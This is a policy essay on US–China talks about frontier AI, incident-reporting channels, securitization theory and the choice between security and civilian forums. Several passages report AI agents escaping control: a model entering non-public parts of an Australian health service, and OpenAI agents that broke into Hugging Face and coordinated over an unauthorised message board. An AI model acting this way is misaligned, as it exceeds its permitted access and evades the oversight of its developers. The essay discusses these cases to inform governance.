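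Too much else had changed by 2026 to conclude that economic officials succeeded where security officials had failed. The models were far more capable, the two presidents were meeting every few months, and both wanted to extend a trade truce. And the Lima statement, the only one of these agreements about nuclear weapons, came from the Biden administration, whose security officials had led in Geneva.

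### One agreement in two texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, sets the passages from the two accounts side by side.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
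| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts differ mainly in one word. The American text uses "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Berkowitz explained in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An American reader might wrongly take it to mean that the presidents had set up a forum only on AI far beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Chinese officials went on writing "AI", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement without mentioning any change of name.

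The White House's choice of word could still matter, because a legislator who reads about a US–China channel for "super intelligence incidents" may picture something much more dangerous than a faulty coding assistant, though the channel might cover either.

China's account of the presidents' meeting went further than the shared passage. As quoted by Lonergan, it called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and said that AI "must be kept under human control". This is broader but vaguer than the Lima statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

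Officials on each side then described the dialogue in ways the other would not accept. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, linked the dialogue to the "constructive strategic stability" that Trump and Xi had promised in May and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

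Guo's remark is the closest either government has come to classifying AI as a strategic stability issue. But he used the phrase in the loose Chinese sense. He did not mention nuclear forces, and trade negotiators were responsible for the dialogue he described.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a New York gala for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, and to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His wording on human judgement was close to China's in September. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that "we should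 harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

This was an American list, and China's public summary contained no such details. Nor did it include any promise to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

Sharing test methods is a sensible first step. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the dangerous information is who is ahead, and a laboratory can explain how it tests a model for hacking skills without revealing the model's score. Sometimes, though, the method itself gives information away. If only a very capable model could fail a test, sharing that test may suggest that the laboratory has such a model or expects to build one.

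Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had talked about "SI" and agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. On the day of the meeting he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

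It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. Two days before the summit, they had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). News reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents but no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If they counted the conversation, its known product was the phrase "minimum guardrails", which neither president had defined.

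### Separate military and nuclear talks

The September summit also produced a plan to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and improving communication between the two militaries, according to China's foreign ministry (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Neither government presented the memorandum as part of the AI dialogue. An AI incident involving a weapon might therefore concern both the AI and military channels, and the public texts do not specify which officials should call first.

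The nuclear talks were a third track. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, also on 19 November, they repeated the 1985 formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Drawing on the Chinese account and Putin's press conference, the Arms Control Association reports that they also discussed Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula, the law of the sea and the International Criminal Court. AI appears in neither the joint declaration nor that list. Public accounts of summits are selective, so one of the three may have raised it, but there is no sign that it was on the agenda.

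By early December 2026 the two governments had talked about frontier AI without putting it on a nuclear agenda, so the civilian route that critics of securitization recommend does exist. The talks can't refute the securitization objection, because critics predict harm from strategic stability dialogues and would expect a quiet few months in a Treasury channel.

Baptista and Chen point out that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability. Washington has no equivalent office and divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. If China's arms control diplomats took over the dialogue from its trade negotiators, Washington might send nuclear officials to match them, even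 though nobody had decided to put AI on a nuclear agenda.

Depending on trade negotiators is also risky because China could drop AI talks over tariffs as easily as it dropped its nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. The Cold War hotline did not depend on any other negotiation, which helped keep it available when relations were bad.

### When to send an alert

Lonergan judged the 2026 arrangements to be confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures work only if people know when to use them, but the two governments have not said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

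A recent accident shows how hard the criteria would be to write. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether this was a national security incident or an embarrassing bug. A low threshold would fill the channel with trivial reports, but a high one would leave out the strange early failures that other laboratories most need to hear about.

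The naval agreement avoided this problem because both crews could see a near-collision. With AI, often only the company that built the model knows at first what went wrong. The company may not want to tell its own government, which may not want to tell a rival that an American laboratory has lost control of a model.

The government receiving an alert also has to believe it, since a government that had attacked on purpose could claim an accident too. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to report 80% of real accidents and to pass off 40% of attacks as accidents. These figures are invented to illustrate how the channel would work. If Washington calls to report an accident, the chance that it was one rises from 50% to 67%. If Washington stays silent, the chance falls to 25%, because Beijing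 would have expected a call about a real accident.

So once a channel exists, a government that stays silent looks guilty. That is dangerous if officials are slow to use the channel, and China has a poor record of answering military calls. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Junior Chinese officers have little freedom to speak to Americans. Freeman thinks the leadership may need days to settle on a response, but an automated cyberattack could be over in minutes.

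Defenders can reply that a slow channel is still useful after the first few minutes, when leaders are deciding whether to retaliate. The governments could also make silence less dangerous by promising to send a quick message saying only that the sender has seen the problem and is investigating. That would be easier to agree on than a definition of every possible incident.

### Safeguards proposed by unofficial experts

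Some American and Chinese experts have tried to fill these gaps themselves. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its work helps inform official talks. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in September 2026, shortly before the New York meeting.

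Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to tell any of these from a deliberate order.

Jiang wanted explicit red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and health care. He also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two governments could use the phrase for very different degrees of machine autonomy, as they could with the Lima statement. Finally, he proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised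 or still under investigation.

These proposals go well beyond what the governments agreed to two weeks later. The official channel sets no red lines and grew out of economic talks, whereas Jiang wants a military hotline. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

Most of the proposals concern nuclear command and military cyber operations, which armed forces already control, so they belong with the narrow agenda and should not worry most critics. The exception is protecting banks and hospitals. Someone can use a frontier model sold to the public to attack a bank, and governments that made a promise about such attacks would soon face questions about who trained the model and how they had tested it. In this way, a military hotline set up for nuclear command could gradually expand to cover commercial AI, even if each addition was sensible.

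### Talks as a way to learn China's weaknesses

Some former American officials support the talks for a less cooperative reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that dialogue was a matter of national "self-preservation". She argued that Washington learns from it where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. In remarks that Chow quotes, she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

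Chu's argument could help a president defend talks against hawks at home. Better knowledge of China's progress might also calm officials who had exaggerated it.

But the argument is in tension with R3. If Chinese officials believe that Americans come to the talks to find weaknesses, they will disclose less and send people whose job is to protect secrets. Chu also wants to learn about China's progress, and that kind of information made a close race riskier in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting more cautiously, by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he thinks distrust could slow even that.

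### Whether the talks restrained the race or fed it

There is little sign of restraint. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Just before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department issued its rule on chips rented through data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip curbs among the main threats to the US–China thaw.

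No public evidence connects the curbs with the talks. A critic might still suspect that the curbs were a concession made to secure the talks, like the promises Kennedy made to his generals for the test ban. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one: the United States had been tightening chip rules since 2022 and would probably have closed this gap anyway.

Xi still met Trump despite the curbs and said relations were improving, which is mildly encouraging. He may have cared more about tariffs than about AI, but the AI talks continued after a provocation of a kind that has ended other talks.

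There is also little sign that the talks intensified the race. Bessent made his most alarming remark before the New York meeting, and by November he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". This change is consistent with the hope that negotiators grow calmer once talks begin. But he made the November remark at a gala for people who favour good relations with China, and he might have said the same thing there in August.

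The visible evidence supports the defenders on military control. Civilians led every American delegation, and the Pentagon did not take over the AI channel. Secrecy is harder to judge. The governments have published only a few sentences about the dialogue. They may have agreed on little else, or they may prefer to keep the details private.

Ten weeks is too short to find an effect of the talks on the race. Companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead, and both governments had reasons to spend more on AI whatever their negotiators said. To measure the talks' effect, a researcher would need to know what Washington and Beijing would have done without them. Neither government has disclosed how likely it thinks the other is to hold back, so nobody can tell whether the talks have moved either estimate towards the trust threshold in the game of restraint.

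The record does rule out two extreme positions. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within three weeks of Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter, which contradicts the view of some hawks that countries in a serious AI race can't usefully discuss it. Talks in a bank between a finance minister and a vice premier also began to deal with incidents that threaten national security, although some supporters of security talks imply that only a security venue can do this.

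R3 remains a promise. As far as the public knows, nobody has used the channel, and its basic rules are still missing. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least say who will answer an alert. The first real alert would be better evidence than any summit because it would show whether officials call in time and whether the other side believes them.

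## When a danger belongs in a security forum

Step 4 of the objection is that the harms of discussing frontier AI in a security venue outweigh what the talks achieve. Governments can instead discuss AI through civilian ministries, scientific panels or unofficial meetings of experts, so a security venue is justified only if it can do something that these can't. Campaigners on pollution and AIDS faced a similar choice decades ago, when some wanted their cause treated as a security issue.

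### Arguments from pollution and AIDS

In the journal *Millennium* in 1990, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney made the best-known case against linking the environment to national security. He published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. He thought the two had little in common. Disease and accidents kill people too, he argued, and if every such danger counts as a security threat, the term stops meaning anything. Polluters often live in the same country as their victims. Armies are secretive, centralised and hierarchical, whereas reducing pollution requires almost everyone to build, farm and dispose of waste differently.

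Supporters of linking the environment to security hoped it would make people act urgently. Deudney replied that the public soon tires of a crisis and that "crash" solutions are often bad ones, such as the synthetic fuels programme prompted by the 1970s energy crisis. Like Wæver, he noted that polluters seldom mean harm. He also feared that Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about restoring their own forests.

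Deudney's argument doesn't apply to all of frontier AI, because he accepted that national security is about organised violence. It applies to a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files, since the people who can fix that work at software companies, but not to AI built for war. On this reasoning, governments should divide AI between forums according to its use, which is difficult with general-purpose models.

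Ozone depletion may show what can be achieved without treating a danger as a security issue. Sears counted the response to it as a success for the humanity-centred account. But according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy thought the American response may have worked so well because people saw ozone depletion as a "public health and chemical hazard problem" and not a security threat. He warned that a security alarm can draw attention to the cost of acting as well as to the danger. If he was right, the clearest of Sears's successes owed little to security language.

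AIDS is a harder case because treating it as a security issue had more potential benefits. Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, expected this to bring attention and money to the pandemic. But it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first, because a state's security depends on them, and help other countries only out of narrow self-interest. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle the dilemma, but that people aware of the dilemma could at least try to limit the dangers.

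Frontier AI has less need of the money and attention that security status can bring, because it already attracts enormous amounts of both. Research on making it safe gets far less. Security status would therefore help only if the extra money went to safety research, but a frightened defence ministry may prefer to spend it on more capable models.

Selgelid and Enemark's *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* discusses a stricter rule, under which governments might reserve security treatment for pathogens that spread rapidly, because such treatment can suspend ordinary rights. AI agents that copy themselves between computers could pass a similar test more easily than HIV. Most concerns about AI, including its effect on jobs, would fail it.

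### Floyd's conditions

Rita Floyd's *Symposium introduction* summarises her theory of securitization, which adapts the rules philosophers use to judge wars. Her definition of securitization is more demanding than the Copenhagen School's. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she calls it merely "rhetorical" when an audience accepts that there is a threat but nobody with power changes their behaviour. Her theory mainly concerns measures that reasonable people would reject in normal times. On this view, an agenda item needs no special justification, but the June access directive does, and so would a dialogue that led to more measures like it.

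Floyd sets five conditions for starting.

**Just reason** requires a real existential threat with a high enough probability. The threat can be to people's lives or to the essential character of a political order. AI that could disarm a nuclear power or help someone start a deadly pandemic would qualify if it were likely enough, but experts dispute whether it is. A Chinese lead in AI would qualify only if someone showed that it endangered American lives or the American political order.

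Human beings are always a "just referent", meaning that they always deserve protection. A state is one only if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders. American and Chinese negotiators would not agree on whether the Communist Party's rule meets that standard. They could avoid the argument by stating that the talks are meant to protect their two populations.

**Right intention.** Those who declare the threat must sincerely intend to remove it. The judges in the Anthropic cases disagreed about whether the Pentagon was sincere. Outsiders can hardly check this when officials keep their reasons secret.

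**Proportionality** requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the declared threat. This is a stricter version of step 4. Officials who want to protect people from escaped models can't count the profits of American AI companies as a benefit. Perry World House could count the help that AI talks would give to nuclear diplomacy only if nuclear war were the declared threat.

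**Chance of success.** Securitization must have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics. The case for securitizing frontier AI is weakest on this condition, because governments have barely tried the alternatives. By early December 2026, the US–China incident channel was about ten weeks old, and California's reporting law had been in force for less than a year.

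Meeting all five makes securitization permissible but not obligatory. In the later *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only as a last resort.

Floyd also limits what officials may do after declaring a threat. Their measures must address only that threat, cause as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. The June directive does badly by these standards. It cut off citizens of allied countries because one technique could get past a model's safeguards. Officials must also stop when the threat has gone, and preferably say so in public. The Commerce Department did lift its controls within weeks.

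The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would use such a list, because they often deny that they are securitizing anything and in an emergency feel they have no time to deliberate. Loader also quotes Floyd's admission that perhaps no real case has ever met her conditions. But a critic of AI talks can use the condition about alternatives without accepting the rest of the theory. That condition requires anyone who proposes a security venue to explain why a milder forum would do worse.

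### AIDS and climate at the Security Council

The UN Security Council first debated a health problem on 10 January 2000, when US Vice President Al Gore chaired a session on AIDS in Africa. McInnes (2006), in *HIV/aids and security*, considers the Council's intervention critical in securitizing the disease. The Council linked AIDS to instability within states, threats to national security and danger to peacekeepers, and linked war to the spread of the virus. McInnes finds the evidence for these claims weaker than the Council had suggested.

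In July 2000 the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on HIV/AIDS that mostly concerned peacekeepers. It asked for better training in HIV prevention and encouraged governments to offer soldiers voluntary testing. These measures were modest, but the Council was acting on something it controlled, since it sends peacekeepers to war zones.

Funding followed in 2003, when President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad. The State Department coordinated the programme, and the Pentagon ran a small part of it for foreign armies. Soldiers therefore got some special attention, as Elbe feared, but the military did not take over. It is hard to say how much of the money resulted from the Council's debate, because the price of treatment had also fallen sharply and activists and churches had campaigned for years.

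The UN Security Council first debated climate change in April 2007, at Britain's request. Many developing countries objected that the subject belonged in the General Assembly and the UN climate negotiations, where every country has a say. In 2011 the Council acknowledged in a statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats. It later mentioned climate change in resolutions on particular conflicts, but not as a general security issue.

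Ireland and Niger brought a draft resolution on climate change to a vote in the UN Security Council in December 2021. The draft asked the secretary-general to make climate-related security risk a central part of conflict prevention, and 113 countries sponsored it, according to Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021). Twelve members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed.

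The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records the objectors' different reasons. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft would distract from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. India objected to giving responsibility to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. China's ambassador used the scholars' term and warned against the "securitization" of climate issues. He feared it would give rich countries new excuses to avoid cutting emissions and helping poorer countries.

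Some supporters had doubts too. Kenya voted for the draft but would not sponsor a text that lacked broad agreement. France worried that a veto would set back discussion of the subject, according to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the draft's main purpose as symbolic.

Niger's ambassador asked why the Security Council could adopt a resolution on Covid-19 but not on the climate. One answer is that the Covid resolution of July 2020 called for a pause in fighting, which is the Council's business. The objectors may also have had selfish motives, since Russia sells oil and gas and India wanted climate talks to focus on money that rich countries had promised. But they were right that cutting emissions depended on other forums. Governments had reached the Paris Agreement in 2015 through the UN's climate negotiations, without the Council's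 help and without giving armies control of climate policy.

### AI at the Security Council

Britain brought AI to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. Before the meeting, Security Council Report (2023), which monitors the Council's work, expected members to disagree about whether it was the right forum, and they did. According to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us". He wanted a scientific discussion of AI's risks on "specialized platforms" and expected it to take years. He named a group of government experts on autonomous weapons and another UN group on the security of information technology, and said that repeating their work would be counterproductive.

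Polyanskiy had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. It answered that AI could, and listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then told the Council that attempts to draw a general connection between AI and such threats were "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him.

His point about forums was better than his evidence, but neither of the groups he named was responsible for dealing with civilian models that escape from their developers, so in 2023 the proper specialised forum did not yet exist. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which suggests that the choice of forum was not his only concern. Ghana's representative was more constructive. He also thought that rules for AI should not be left to the Council alone, but he proposed that governments voluntarily notify each other about their AI-enabled systems and policies.

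The United States held a second formal meeting in December 2024, and South Korea held a debate on 24 September 2025. By then the General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said they would give every country "a seat at the table", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries that distrust each other would need technology to verify their agreements. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected international governance of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

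France called a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, the Council's first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. This supports step 1 to some extent, because a government that wants the Council to discuss AI has to connect it with threats to peace. But France described a danger to everyone rather than a contest that one nation had to win.

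The four invited speakers, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, all wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels that included both governments and companies running critical infrastructure. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions, and warned against fear-based stories about AI. Almost all of this is work for civilian regulators and engineers, although the speakers proposed it in the world's most prominent security venue.

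Governments remained divided. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. According to Xinhua's Chinese service, Russia's representative now wanted each country to set its own AI controls and governments to conduct any dialogue by consensus. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). On 24 November the Council met again, this time to discuss AI, drones and whether efforts to resolve conflicts could keep pace with them (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

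These meetings have brought attention but little else. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that the Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI. The Council also struggles to decide who is responsible for AI-enabled harm, because it was designed to deal with identifiable states. The paper recommends regular briefings and better use of existing tools, since the permanent members would not agree on a new body.

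### Why AIDS and climate are weak guides to AI

No Council debate in these cases gave armed forces control of the subject. That counts against the broadest version of step 2, in which security status by itself brings in the military. But armed forces had little to gain from controlling AIDS clinics or emissions targets. AI can help them find targets, break into networks and plan campaigns, so they have more reason to want control of it.

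The cases provide even less evidence about step 3. No country gains an advantage over a rival by having more AIDS, and the countries that gain by polluting don't do it out of fear of a neighbour's emissions. The Council also differs from a strategic stability dialogue because its formal debates are public and include countries without nuclear weapons, whereas nuclear officials would discuss AI in private. The private setting makes secrecy a greater risk, but it also makes mistakes easier to admit.

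### Four forums

The main alternatives to a strategic stability dialogue are a separate, civilian-led government dialogue, a scientific body, and unofficial talks. The clearest example of a scientific body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly limited the panel and the UN's global dialogue on AI governance to non-military AI, and handles military AI in a separate process.

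The ratings for steps 1 to 3 in this comparison are judgments, based on who usually attends and what their jobs reward.

| | Strategic stability dialogue | Civilian-led dialogue | UN scientific panel | Unofficial expert talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who attends** | Nuclear, defence and foreign ministry officials | Economic and technology officials, perhaps with testing institutes | Independent experts from many countries | Academics, former officials, sometimes engineers |
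| **What they can disclose** | Some military secrets, to each other | Incident reports and test methods | Public evidence and what companies volunteer | Personal views and unclassified research |
| **What they can agree** | Rules for armed forces | Alerts, testing standards, rules for companies | Definitions and findings | Proposals for governments |
| **Step 1: national survival** | High | Moderate, higher if leaders talk of a race | Low | Low to moderate |
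| **Step 2: military control and secrecy** | High | Moderate, mainly secrecy | Low | Low, higher if officials direct the talks |
| **Step 3: faster racing** | High if they compare models, lower if they discuss accidents | Moderate | Low, unless reports reveal who is ahead | Low |

A forum with a civilian title won't necessarily get a low rating. For example, the Treasury-led talks of 2026 began in the same month that Bessent made his most alarming remark about China. A strategic stability dialogue that discussed only accidents could be calmer than a trade meeting about chips.

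### A notice that a model has escaped

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how fast AI agents can act. OpenAI's agents coordinated it through an unauthorised message board. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or almost 150 an hour.

Both companies are American. Suppose instead that an American developer finds its agents running on servers in China and doesn't know how many copies exist. The US government would want the Chinese government to believe it was an accident, to help find the agents, and not to retaliate while engineers shut them down.

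**Strategic stability dialogue.** Delegates meet too rarely to handle the notice at a session, but they could have set up a line for it in advance. The United States and Russia have notified each other of missile launches through centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. A Chinese duty officer who received a similar notice about AI could alert commanders within minutes. The officer would be less help in finding the agents, because cloud companies employ the people who can do that. American officers might also leave how the model escaped out of the notice, because someone could use the same method in an attack.

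In a civilian-led dialogue, economic or technology officials could send Chinese cloud companies the agents' account names and network addresses, and warn banks to watch for them. At July's rate, the agents would take about 900 more actions during a six-hour delay in approving the message. The larger problem is that the Chinese army might notice the intrusion first. The Chinese civilian who took the American call would then have to persuade officers who had not heard the explanation themselves, and could not tell them what American forces intended to do.

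A scientific panel is too slow to help in the first hours of an incident. The UN panel published its account of the July incident in September, when the General Assembly opened. A panel could still help before an escape by defining what governments should report, and afterwards by giving both countries an account that neither government had written. But it would depend on the developer for records, and a full technical explanation could help others repeat the escape.

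**Unofficial expert talks.** Unofficial experts would do more good by rehearsing the whole sequence before an incident than by calling each other during one. A rehearsal could reveal, for instance, that the two sides use "escaped" to mean different things, or that nobody has the right cloud company's phone number. During an incident, an American researcher who knew a Chinese engineer could call at once, and the two might locate the agents before either government had approved a statement. But a personal assurance is not binding, and Chinese officers would have little reason to trust it.

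No single forum can do all of this. The civilian channel is best placed to contain the AI agents, but if the agents reached a military network, someone would also have to speak for the armed forces.

### What only soldiers can promise

The strongest argument for a security venue starts from that gap. A treasury secretary can tell Beijing that an accident has happened, but can't promise that American military hackers will stay out of Chinese networks during the search. A vice premier responsible for trade can't say which intrusions the Chinese army would treat as the start of a war. The officers who plan operations and control forces have to work out such rules, and they won't discuss the details with trade negotiators.

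Threats against data centres also belong in a security forum. If either military has plans to sabotage the other's AI projects, as "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, a civilian agreement that doesn't cover those plans leaves out one of the most likely ways an AI dispute could become a war. In a nuclear dialogue, the two sides could at least agree not to attack computers that also support nuclear command.

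Armed forces can sometimes help without taking over. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, President Barack Obama promised about 3,000 troops to build clinics and support health workers in West Africa. Two days later, the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The soldiers eventually went home, and fighting the disease remained the work of doctors. But Obama had committed the troops before the Council acted, so the case supports using soldiers more than using a security forum.

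Presidents can commit armed forces in any forum, as Biden and Xi showed at Lima, and a civilian-led delegation could include a few officers. Critics can therefore accept that soldiers must take part and still oppose letting them set the agenda. Defenders can reply that a president's promise does little to help a duty officer in an emergency unless the two militaries have already agreed what to do.

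This argument supports security talks about how armed forces should respond to an AI accident. It gives much less support to talks about who is training which models, which the wide proposal also includes. A Chinese officer doesn't need to know the test scores of America's best model to agree on how to treat a report that a model has escaped.

A defender of the wide proposal would say that the two subjects are hard to separate. If Chinese generals believe that America is months from a decisive lead, they may refuse to promise restraint until they know how close America is. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked without limiting the number of ships, but neither navy believed that the other's next ship might decide the contest.
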